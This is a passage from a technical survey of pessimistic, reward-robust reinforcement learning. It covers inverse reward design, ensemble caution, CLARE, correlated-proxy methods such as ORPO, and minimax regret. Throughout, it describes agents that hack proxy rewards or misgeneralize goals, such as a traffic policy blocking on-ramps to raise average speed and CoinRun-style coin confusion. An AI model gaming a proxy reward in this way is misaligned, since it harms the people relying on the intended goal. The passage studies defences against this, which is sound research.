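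So the method lowers the probability of rewards that training would have exposed as wrong, but leaves the odds between "end" and "coin" unchanged from the prior. This is also a weakness. In CoinRun the designers correctly wrote "coin", but inverse reward design would still not shift the odds towards it, because it uses the written reward only for the behaviour it produces in training. A designer who had thought about moved coins could avoid this by including levels with moved coins in M̃.

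### From a posterior to a cautious plan

Maximizing the average reward over the posterior would waste the work of computing it, because for a weighted sum the result is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose reward is highest under the least favourable weights in the sample:

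$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Sampling makes the planner less sensitive to far-fetched candidates. The maximin robot gave up 0.4 for the sake of "coin" even if "coin" had a probability of only 0.1%. A sample of 20 rewards includes a candidate that unlikely only about 2% of the time, but it almost always includes one with a probability of 48%.

A second version of the planner takes the minimum over the candidate rewards separately at every step. Suppose a robot meets two new terrains, and one candidate reward gives +1 for the first and −1 for the second, while another does the reverse. A path that crosses one cell of each is worth 0 under both candidates, but this planner values it at −2. Taking the minimum separately at every step is the reward counterpart of rectangularity in the dynamics.

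The more cautious step-by-step version was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that sampling explains the difference. To avoid lava, the step-by-step planner needs only one sampled reward that penalizes lava, whereas a planner that uses one reward for the whole trajectory needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain. Both planners must also give the candidate rewards a common zero point, since adding a constant to one reward can change which is the worst.

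### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. In the test maps, 5% of the cells are lava. They compared the cautious planner with a literal one that maximized the proxy reward, and counted how often each one's path included lava.

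| Version | What the robot perceives | What goes wrong with the proxy reward | Result with cautious planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava made no difference in training, so it may be anything | The robot avoids lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other | The robot enters such cells less often and prefers targets on which both sensors agree |
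| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a different distribution for each terrain | A regression fitted to dirt, grass and targets gives lava an arbitrary value | About as good as with the indicators |
| Classifier | The output of a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and targets | The classifier may label lava as a target | Much harder for both planners |

They published the rates as a bar chart without exact figures, but the direction is clear. The raw-observation result is the most encouraging, because nobody had built an indicator for lava or thought of penalizing it. In that experiment, the proxy gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Many weightings of the 50 numbers reproduce the right behaviour on those three terrains, and some of them also penalize lava, which was enough for the planner to avoid it.

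The same reasoning makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "a giant pot of gold". They expect that robots will have to ask the designer more questions. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) built a version that does this and presented it partly as a response to goal misgeneralization. The robot collects the environments it meets in use into batches. For each batch, a program picks a few candidate rewards that should be the most informative to compare. A person then chooses, for each environment, the candidate that leads to the best behaviour there. While the robot is still uncertain about the reward, it plans for either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the average minus a penalty for variance. Liampas reports that this method adapted quickly to features absent from earlier environments.

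A single question about a level where the two rewards differ would decide between "end" and "coin", which would stay tied after any number of questions about ordinary training levels. Such levels are more likely to appear in environments collected during use than in the original training set, but the robot has to behave safely in them before anyone answers.

### Learning to be cautious

Inverse reward design needs a list of features and a formula for how designers choose rewards. But a neural network can learn a reward function directly from examples, and an ensemble of separately trained networks can stand in for the posterior over reward functions. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to study uncertainty about rewards alone. It treats the transitions as known throughout, so any caution in its results comes from that uncertainty.

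Their planner uses a criterion called k-of-N. It draws N reward functions from the ensemble, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, adjusts the policy to do better under those, and repeats. In effect it looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{r_1,\dots,r_N}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_{(i)}(\pi)\right]$$

where V₍₁₎ is the lowest of the N values V(π; P, r₁), …, V(π; P, r_N), V₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. The same P appears in all of them. If k equals N, this is the ordinary average. If k is 1 and N is large, it approaches the worst case.

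Designers can therefore choose how pessimistic to be. For example, the robot with 90% credence in "end" and 10% in "coin" succeeds in its walks with probability 0.9. With k at 1, walking to the end is worth 0.9 if all N draws are "end" and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9 × 0.9ᴺ. Calling a person is worth 0.5, so the robot walks if N is 5 (0.53) and calls if N is 6 (0.48). If its credence in "coin" were 0.1%, it would still walk at N = 20.

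In the main experiment, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten correspond to the digits, and each earns 1 if it matches the image and 0 if it doesn't. The eleventh, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. They trained 2,000 networks on 60,000 digit images to predict these rewards, then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. The baseline picked the action with the highest reward predicted by a single network.

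| Images | Most cautious policy (1-of-20) asks for help | Baseline asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | About 2% |
| Letters | 68% | About 1% |

The agent learned that the eleventh action was safe without being told. That action's reward was the same for every training image, so the networks learned to predict that constant and agreed on it for new images too. They disagreed about the other ten actions, so the worst-case predicted rewards for those were low. On digit images it had not seen before, the same policy asked for help only 2% of the time, and every policy labelled between 96% and 99% of the digits correctly. The ensemble could therefore distinguish a new example of a familiar kind from a new kind of image, which a planner that avoided all novelty could not do.

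The 89% and 68% figures are for policies computed separately for each image. When the researchers computed one policy for all the clothing images, the most cautious version asked for help only 29% of the time, and on letters the rate never exceeded 6%. A single reward function then had to be bad on average over thousands of images, so it couldn't be the worst one for each. Both here and with the step-by-step planner in Lavaland, much of the useful caution came from letting the worst reward function change from one decision to the next.

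An ensemble also has to learn what is safe before it can be cautious. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained with only 1% of the images, greater pessimism no longer led to more requests for help, because the networks had too little data to agree that asking for help gave a constant reward. With 10% of the images, the pessimistic policies asked for help even more than with the full set.

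In a harder version, the agent can't ask for help. The action for digit a earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Every blind guess is therefore worth −0.1 on average, but guessing a higher digit risks a larger loss. When shown clothing, the more pessimistic policies chose lower digits. In another version, asking for help was worth 0.05 when a signal in the input marked help as available and −11/9 otherwise. The more pessimistic policies often asked for help on clothing when it was available and never when it wasn't, so they hadn't just learned that one action is always safe.

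The driving task adds planning over several steps. A car on a two-lane road earns 1 for every space it moves forward, loses 2 for every space in the ditch, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the new version they also appear on the road. Policies that averaged over the ensemble almost always drove at full speed. More pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds, because some of the networks had extended the penalty for collisions from the ditch to the road.

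This resembles the CoinRun shift more closely than the digit task does, since familiar objects turn up in unfamiliar places. But the planner had an exact model of how the car would respond to its controls. Mohammedalamen and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. Snow changes how the road looks, which may make a reward model unreliable, and reduces the tyres' grip, which changes the dynamics. Their method deals only with the change in appearance. It assumes certainty about transitions, which they call a strong assumption, and they say that sound planning without it seems to require policies that depend on the whole history.

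### When the agent can't see the reward

Agents often have to act where nobody is scoring them. A monitored Markov decision process represents this by adding a monitor that determines when the agent sees its reward. Unseen rewards still count. The problem is solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent can't tell apart from the true one, and unsolvable otherwise.

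In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) studied a robot that waters plants in a room where it sees rewards only in the left half. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot can't rule out that nobody wants the plants on the right watered. A robot with a learned reward model watered both halves almost equally well, since a plant on the right looks like one on the left. It had made a correct assumption that it couldn't check against the evidence it had.

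The assumption failed when the researchers put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants there. Its inputs distinguished ordinary plants ([1,1,0]) from cacti ([0,1,1]), so the failure came from how the reward model generalized.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then used a garden where the left half had ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also had plants with new codes. A policy based on one reward model watered plants with the code [1,0,0] about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the left half. They suggest that this code, the reverse of a cactus's, made the new plants look like a "super-plant". With an ensemble of 500 reward models, the 1-of-10 policy watered these plants about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants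 somewhat more.

The case for pessimism is weaker than this reduction suggests. The much less pessimistic 5-of-10 policy achieved almost the same reduction. The main comparison has no policy that averages the 500 models, so averaging may account for part of the effect. The confidence interval for the single-model policy runs from 0.8 to 8 waterings per episode, which suggests that some models strongly favoured the new plant and others didn't. An ensemble can use this kind of disagreement. The experiment also didn't define what the new plants needed, so the cautious robot may have let plants that needed water dry out.

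### Low reward where data are scarce

Demonstrations are another source of evidence about the intended goal. Offline inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a fixed set of them, without letting the agent try anything out. A flexible reward model may then give high scores to situations the data don't cover. In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this by making the reward itself pessimistic.

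CLARE starts with expert demonstrations, a larger set of lower-quality behaviour and a model of the dynamics that it learns from both. It alternates between improving a policy inside that model and adjusting the reward function r to reduce the loss

$$L(r \mid \pi) = Z_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\beta r] \;+\; Z_\beta\,\psi(r)$$

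Reducing the first term lowers the reward of the policy's behaviour in the simulated environment. The next two terms raise the reward of what the expert did and of selected examples from all the data, with a weight β(s,a) for each state and action. (This β is unrelated to the designer's skill in inverse reward design.) The last term keeps the reward from growing too large, and Z_β is a constant that balances the weights. Simulated behaviour that strays from the data therefore loses reward through the first term, and the next two terms do not restore it.

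This looks like doubt about rewards, but Yue and colleagues choose the weights by how accurately the model predicts transitions. They do so because of a bound on the policy's shortfall from the expert:

$$J(\pi^{E}) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[D(T,\hat{T})\right] \;+\; 2D(\hat{\rho}^{\pi},\tilde{\rho}^{E}) \;+\; 2D(\tilde{\rho}^{E},\rho^{E})$$

J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and true rewards lie between −1 and 1. D is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first term measures the error of the learned transitions T̂ along the policy's simulated path. The second measures how far that path departs from the demonstrations, and the third measures how well the demonstrations represent the expert. At γ = 0.9, an average transition error of 0.01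 adds 0.18 to the permitted shortfall.

To make this bound small, CLARE gives a positive weight to data where the model predicts best and a negative weight to expert actions where it predicts much worse. In the ideal version, that negative weight exactly cancels the credit the expert's choice would otherwise receive. At γ = 0.9, this happens once the transition error exceeds the smallest error anywhere by about 0.11.

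Suppose that hospital porters always take a lift, but the robot's model predicts the lift badly. CLARE may then learn a reward function that gives no credit for using the lift, even though the demonstrations clearly show that the porters want to use it. Avoiding the lift may be sensible for a robot that has to act with this model. But a robot that can predict lifts accurately would still get no reward for using one if it were later given the same reward function. The reward function alone doesn't show whether a low reward means that the experts avoid something or that the model can't predict it.

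Yue and colleagues found that the mixture works well when the environment stays the same. In tests on simulated walking and running robots with 10,000 recorded steps, CLARE had the highest return in eleven of twelve combinations of robot and data. For the two-legged Walker2d, with half the data from an expert and half from random behaviour, it scored 2,874, against 257 for the best alternative. A policy trained in the real environment with CLARE's reward performed more steadily than one trained with the true reward, which they attribute to the built-in caution. None of these tests separated two goals that the demonstrations had confounded, so they measure how well CLARE performs with scarce data, not whether it prevents goal misgeneralization.

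### When the right reward isn't among the candidates

Planning for the worst candidate reward protects against a harm only if at least one candidate penalizes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a good approximation of the true reward. They mention a version of Lavaland that represents terrain by its colour as an example of where trouble could arise.

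The arithmetic shows how bad this could be. Suppose the inputs are the amounts of red and green, and the candidates are weighted sums of the two with no constant term. Grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. The reward for yellow must then equal the reward for red plus the reward for green, so

$$r(\text{lava}) = r(\text{target}) - r(\text{grass})$$

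Any candidate that gives the target a positive reward and grass a negative one must give lava a higher reward than the target. With the earlier proxy's values of 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, lava's reward is 1.2. Lava has a higher reward than the target in every candidate that fits the designer's wishes, so even the most pessimistic planner sends the robot into the lava.

A richer class of reward functions would solve that problem, but it can't restore information that the inputs leave out. If two situations have the same features, every candidate must give them the same reward, so disagreement among the candidates can't reveal the difference between the situations. The classifier version of Lavaland comes close to this, because the classifier labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or a target before the reward function is applied. A CoinRun agent with an ensemble of reward models would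 face the same limit if the models took their inputs from a network that had never learned to represent coins.

Even with rich inputs and flexible networks, training may not produce the right candidate. The networks in an ensemble usually share their data and design, so they may all learn the same shortcut. In the digit task, the letters on which the most cautious policy didn't ask for help usually resembled digits, such as "o" for 0 or "s" for 5. The networks agreed, so the planner had no reason for caution. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that most of their maze agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. If reward models share that preference, adding more models will not help. An ensemble would have a better chance with the green line, where the choice could depend on the random seed.

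Designers can tell when the set of candidate rewards is too broad, because the robot keeps asking for help or refuses to touch anything new. They get no such warning when the set is too narrow. For example, the robot with the colour inputs would walk into the lava without asking for help.

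## The worst case over every reward that fits a proxy

Designers who worry that their set of candidate rewards is too narrow can include every reward function that fits the evidence, without estimating how probable each one is. Inverse reward design samples its candidates, so it may miss an unlikely one that a planner using the whole set would guard against. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward-robust reinforcement learning as using a set of all plausible reward functions.

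The evidence about the reward can be an expert's behaviour. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) counts as a candidate every weighted sum of known features under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. In its example, an expert chooses the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, over the bottom route, which is worth 90 under both. With ε at 25, both rewards are candidates, because the expert's route is at most 20 worse than the best one. Maximin selects the bottom route because it guarantees 90 instead of 70. A planner that had to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate would take the top route, since the bottom one is worth 10 less under the first reward.

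Huang and colleagues prove that a planner can find the maximin policy in polynomial time, even though the set contains infinitely many rewards. The expert and the robot can work in different environments, as long as the same features describe both environments.

Often, though, designers have no expert, only a proxy they wrote or trained to stand in for the true reward. They then have to decide what it means for another reward to fit the proxy.

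### Small errors and large regret

A reward model with a low average error on recorded behaviour can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the records come from a reference policy that takes actions A and B 49.95% of the time each and action C the remaining 0.1%. The true rewards are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. A reward model learns the rewards for A and B exactly but gives C a reward of 1. Its average error on the records is 0.001, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.997. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always picks C, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

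The average error weights each action by how often the reference policy took it, while regret depends on what other policies do. Let r be the true reward, r̃ the learned one, π* the best policy for r and π̃ the best policy for r̃. Then

$$J(\pi^{*}; r) - J(\tilde{\pi}; r) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\,|r - \tilde{r}| \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\,|r - \tilde{r}|$$

where J is again the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. To keep regret low, the error has to be small wherever these two policies go, and the records may cover neither of them well.

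Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that optimizing a policy against a learned reward changes the situations the policy encounters, so a reward that was accurate in training may still lead to bad behaviour. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true value of the policy it produces.

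Some measures of distance between rewards track regret better than average error does. *STARC* (2023) presents a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that bound worst-case regret from above and below. But measuring a proxy's distance from the true reward requires evaluating the true reward.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They represent that behaviour with a reference policy and require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that this policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference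 policy.

In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps never arrive.

Their remedy, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalizes a policy for leaving the reference policy's usual states and actions. Write μ_π for a policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action. If the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, ORPO maximizes

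$$J(\pi;\tilde r) - \sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^{2}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^{2}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

The penalty grows quickly when the policy does something the reference policy rarely did. It compares whole occupancies because small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

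ORPO still optimizes one fixed proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead plan for the worst reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy. They also fix every candidate's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which we can set to 0 and 1. Every candidate then has the form

$$r = \rho\,\tilde r + \sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\;u$$

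where u is any function with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The adversary can choose only u. It does the most damage by making u low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did. The lowest average that it can achieve gives the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \rho\, J(\pi;\tilde r) \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^{2}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi;\tilde r)^{2}}$$

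The planner thus earns proxy reward and is penalised for unusual behaviour, as with ORPO. The subtraction inside the root removes the part of the change in behaviour that lies along the proxy, which the adversary can't exploit because the correlation is fixed. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly rewrites the worst case over other reward sets as the ordinary return minus a penalty.

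In the example with three actions, always picking C has a worst case of about −1.25, because the reference policy picked it only once in a thousand times. Always picking A has a worst case of about 0.99, so the pessimist picks A even though C has the highest proxy reward.

ORPO would also pick A, and the two methods are closer than they look. The objective that Laidlaw and colleagues use comes from a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy. A little algebra shows that their bound and the exact worst case are positive for the same policies, those with

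$$J(\pi;\tilde r) \;>\; \sqrt{(1-\rho^{2})\,\chi^{2}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

So planning for the exact worst case changes how the planner ranks policies, but it doesn't certify any improvements that the earlier bound would have missed.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on a learned reward. The table lists true rewards in each environment's own units, but the worst-case scores use the standardized rewards, on which the reference policy scores 0.

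| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

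The max-min policies have much better worst cases in most of the environments. ORPO has the higher true reward in traffic, tomatoes and the language model, but it had an advantage because its settings were chosen to give the best true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose them that way.

The reference policy scores 0, and every max-min policy in the table has a negative worst case, so none is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. The optimal solution to the max-min problem can't score below 0, because the planner could copy the reference policy. Training therefore did not find the best policy for its objective. The accompanying convergence theorem guarantees only a policy that small adjustments would hardly improve.

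A narrower, linear version of the set, in which every candidate reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, did better on this measure. Its policies had worst-case scores of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, so they beat the reference policy under every candidate. In the pandemic, the linear version also had the best true reward of any method, −9.9. But when Liu and colleagues recomputed the worst cases with the features of the true reward, some of which were missing in training, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, respectively.

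### Where the reference policy never went

The penalty divides by the reference policy's occupancy, so the theorem requires the new policy to take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state. For any other state-action pair, the correlation, mean and standard deviation place no limits on the reward, and Liu and colleagues write that the adversary can make it "arbitrarily poor". An ideal max-min planner would therefore avoid those pairs whenever it could.

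Sometimes the robot can't avoid new states. If the state includes the coin's position and every coin in the records was at the end of its level, a level with a moved coin consists entirely of new states. Every option there has an unlimited worst case, so maximin can't rank them. The correlation constraint can stop a policy from seeking out strange situations in a familiar environment, but it doesn't help when the environment itself becomes strange, which is how goal misgeneralization appeared in CoinRun.

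Detecting unfamiliar behaviour is also difficult. Both methods train a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancies. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on pairs that the reference policy never visited, and the max-min policy spent none that the network could detect. The worst-case scores in the table exclude this behaviour. The network found no unfamiliar behaviour in the pandemic and glucose policies, but that may only mean that it misses rare events.

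In the tomato world, a version of ORPO with a better-trained network had a worst case of −1.09 on familiar pairs, better than max-min's −1.37, but it visited unfamiliar pairs three times as often. Max-min has the better overall worst case only if the adversary may give unfamiliar pairs rewards below about −13,500.

### Where to put zero

Maximin can give absurd answers if the mean is not fixed. In the earlier example, the robot can walk to the end, walk to the coin or call a person. Adding 1 to every payoff under the reward "coin" changes no preference, because every option gains the same amount.

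| Choice | Value under "end" | Value under "coin" plus 1 | Worst case | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the end | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walk to the coin | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Call a person | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The pessimistic robot now walks to the end instead of calling a person. Every option is now worth at least 1 under "coin", so the worst case always comes from "end", and the robot plans as if "coin" weren't in the set. If we subtract 1 from "coin" instead, the robot walks to the coin. Maximin compares scores across reward functions, but an expert's behaviour doesn't reveal where a reward function's zero should be.

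One remedy is to shift every candidate reward so that all have the same average under a reference policy. If that policy picks each option a third of the time, we subtract about 0.47 from "end" and 1.47 from the shifted "coin". Calling is then worth 0.03 under both rewards, while each walk has a worst case of −0.47, so the pessimist again chooses to call.

But the result depends on the reference policy. Suppose it always walks to the end, as a policy copied from CoinRun training might. Walking to the end is then worth 0 under both rewards, while calling is worth −0.4 under "end" and 0.5 under "coin", so the pessimist walks to the end. Measuring each policy's improvement over a baseline has the same effect, because the baseline's improvement over itself is 0 under every reward. This is useful when the baseline is safe, but if the baseline already pursues the proxy goal, pessimism becomes a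 reason to keep pursuing it.

Minimax regret needs no baseline because it compares options only under the same reward function, so any constant added to that function cancels. The last column of the table is the same as before the shift, and the robot still calls. Regan and Boutilier point out that minimax regret also gives a guarantee. If the chosen policy's highest regret is 0.4, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.4 under any reward in the set.

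This guarantee takes a lot of computation in long tasks. Dynamic programming can solve a maximin problem one stage at a time, but Regan and Boutilier argue that using it for regret would give the adversary too much power by letting it choose new rewards at every stage. They instead solve a series of optimization problems that hold the reward function fixed over time. The exact version needs a binary variable for every state-action pair.

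Regret also depends on scale. If we divide the original "coin" payoffs by ten, again without changing any preference, walking to the end has a regret of at most 0.09 while calling still has 0.4, so a robot that must commit to one option now walks to the end. Fixing the standard deviation prevents this, as does dividing each reward function by its length. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes the latter as a step in computing STARC distances. Any such rule implies a judgement about how much the candidate goals matter relative to one another, and it may treat rewards about scratches and injuries as equally important.

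### How wide should the set be?

Critics of worst-case planning object that a wide enough set makes every action look bad. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes the extreme case for transitions, with relative-entropy sets like Iyengar's. If the rarest transition has an estimated probability of 1%, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state once the limit on relative entropy reaches log 100, or about 4.6. The planner then ignores the estimated probabilities and only tries to avoid the worst path.

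Karwowski and colleagues treat reward functions as vectors and consider every reward within an angle θ of the proxy, after removing differences that don't affect how policies rank. The policy with the best worst-case reward maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty whose weight is proportional to tan θ. Tan θ is 1 at 45 degrees and 5.7 at 80 degrees, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, so the penalty eventually outweighs the proxy reward. Unlike the correlation, the angle also covers states that no reference policy has visited, but using it requires knowing a bound that holds for those states too.

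They also tested a method that stops training before any reward in the set could start to fall. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without this method, and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller for small angles.

Designers can reply that they don't have to choose such a wide set. Liu and colleagues' results support this, but also show that success depends heavily on the choice. The researchers trained policies for nine values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9. In the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with more true reward than the reference policy. In the pandemic and glucose environments, only values of 0.7 and above did. They chose ρ by the worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and this selected a successful value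 in all three environments.

They suggest estimating ρ from a sample of states and actions labeled with the true reward. With 100 independent labels and an observed correlation of 0.7, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79, and a cautious designer could use the lower end. Citing Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results on distribution shift, they also suggest minimizing the worst regret over all values of ρ, but they haven't tested this. Both approaches are limited by the reference policy, because ρ describes only the situations that this policy visits.

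Regan and Boutilier shrink the reward set by asking directly whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number. The question can be about any state, even one the agent has never visited. A person could therefore tell the robot whether reaching the end is worth at least 0.5 when the coin is somewhere else, before the robot has ever seen a moved coin.

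## Where pessimism of one kind protects against errors of the other

Pessimism about dynamics and pessimism about rewards sometimes overlap. In some models, doubt about transitions leads to exactly the same plan as doubt about rewards. In a large set of experiments, agents that were cautious about unfamiliar outcomes often behaved well even though researchers had trained them on the negative of the intended reward.

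### Doubt as a penalty on the policy

A common way to build a reward-robust MDP is to start from a given reward function r₀ and let an adversary change it a little. Suppose that in each state the adversary may change the rewards of the available actions in any way, as long as the squares of the changes add up to no more than the square of a radius αʳ. The permitted changes then form a ball around r₀. Derman and colleagues proved in 2021 that planning against this adversary is the same as ordinary planning with a penalty on the policy. If the adversary may also change the transition probabilities P₀ within a ball of radius αᴾ, a further penalty appears. The worst-case value of a policy π then satisfies

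$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl[r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Bigr] - \alpha^{r}\,\lVert \pi_s \rVert - \gamma\,\alpha^{P}\,\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert \pi_s \rVert$$

Here ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities in state s. It equals 1 if the agent always takes the same action there and is smaller if the agent spreads its choices over several actions, because the adversary then has to spread its changes too. The transition penalty also contains ‖v‖, the size of the values over all states, because a transition error can do more harm when these values are larger. For a reward set of any other shape, the reward penalty is the largest average loss that the adversary can cause.

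Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between route A, worth 1, and route B, worth 0.8. It returns to the same state after each choice, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Reward radius | Transition radius | How often the best policy takes A | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 9 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 75% | 7.0 |
| 0.315 | 0 | 75% | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 69% | 6.4 |

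A transition radius of 0.05 gives the same policy and the same guarantee as a reward radius of 0.315, which is 0.9 × 0.05 × 7.0. The formula implies that such a match always exists. An agent that plans for transition errors in this way is also protected against reward errors of a corresponding size, though not against both kinds of error at once.

This is a real exception to the separation between the two kinds of pessimism, but it is largely due to the shape of the set. The ball includes changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the adversary can remove some of the probability. The robot in the example always returns to the same state, so no genuine transition error could hurt it, yet its guarantee falls from 10 to 7. The radius must also be small for the planning method to work. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, Derman and colleagues require it to be below about 0.011.

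### Rewarding randomness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. Maximum-entropy training adds the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this bonus protects against certain changes in both rewards and dynamics.

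For a single decision, the protected set contains every reward r̃ that satisfies

$$\log \sum_a \exp\bigl(r(a) - \tilde r(a)\bigr) \le \varepsilon$$

The adversary can raise any reward by any amount but can't lower any reward by more than ε. The lowest average reward it can give a policy is the policy's ordinary average reward plus its entropy minus ε. Since ε is the same for every policy, the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is also the maximin policy.

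In Eysenbach and Levine's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and a policy trained with maximum entropy picks the better one 73% of the time. If ε is log 2, the smallest value for which the set of reward functions includes the original, this policy's expected reward is at least 1.62 under every reward function in the set. The minimum is 1.31 for a policy that always picks the better action.

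The set of protected dynamics p̃ has a similar form. With sums in place of the original integrals, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \sum_{a,\,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average is over the policy's own trajectories. The ratio is large when something that was likely in training becomes unlikely. The adversary can spend its budget on a big change in a few states or on small changes in many.

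To get this protection for a positive reward r, designers have to train on a different, more pessimistic reward, (1/T) log r(s,a) plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the number of steps. The proof treats a change in the dynamics as a change in the reward and then applies the result about rewards, so the protection against errors in the dynamics follows from the protection against errors in the reward.

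In one test, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversary had moved. With maximum-entropy training, the robot still succeeded when the hole was 1.5 or 2 centimetres from its usual place, while a robot with standard training failed. Both failed when the hole moved further. Eysenbach and Levine also moved a button that the robot had to press, a change that resembles moving the coin. They explain the robot's success by saying that it had learned many ways to reach the button, some of which still worked. Learning varied movements can help the robot reach nearby positions, but it need not make the robot look for a button on the other side of the room.

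### A different goal is a long way off

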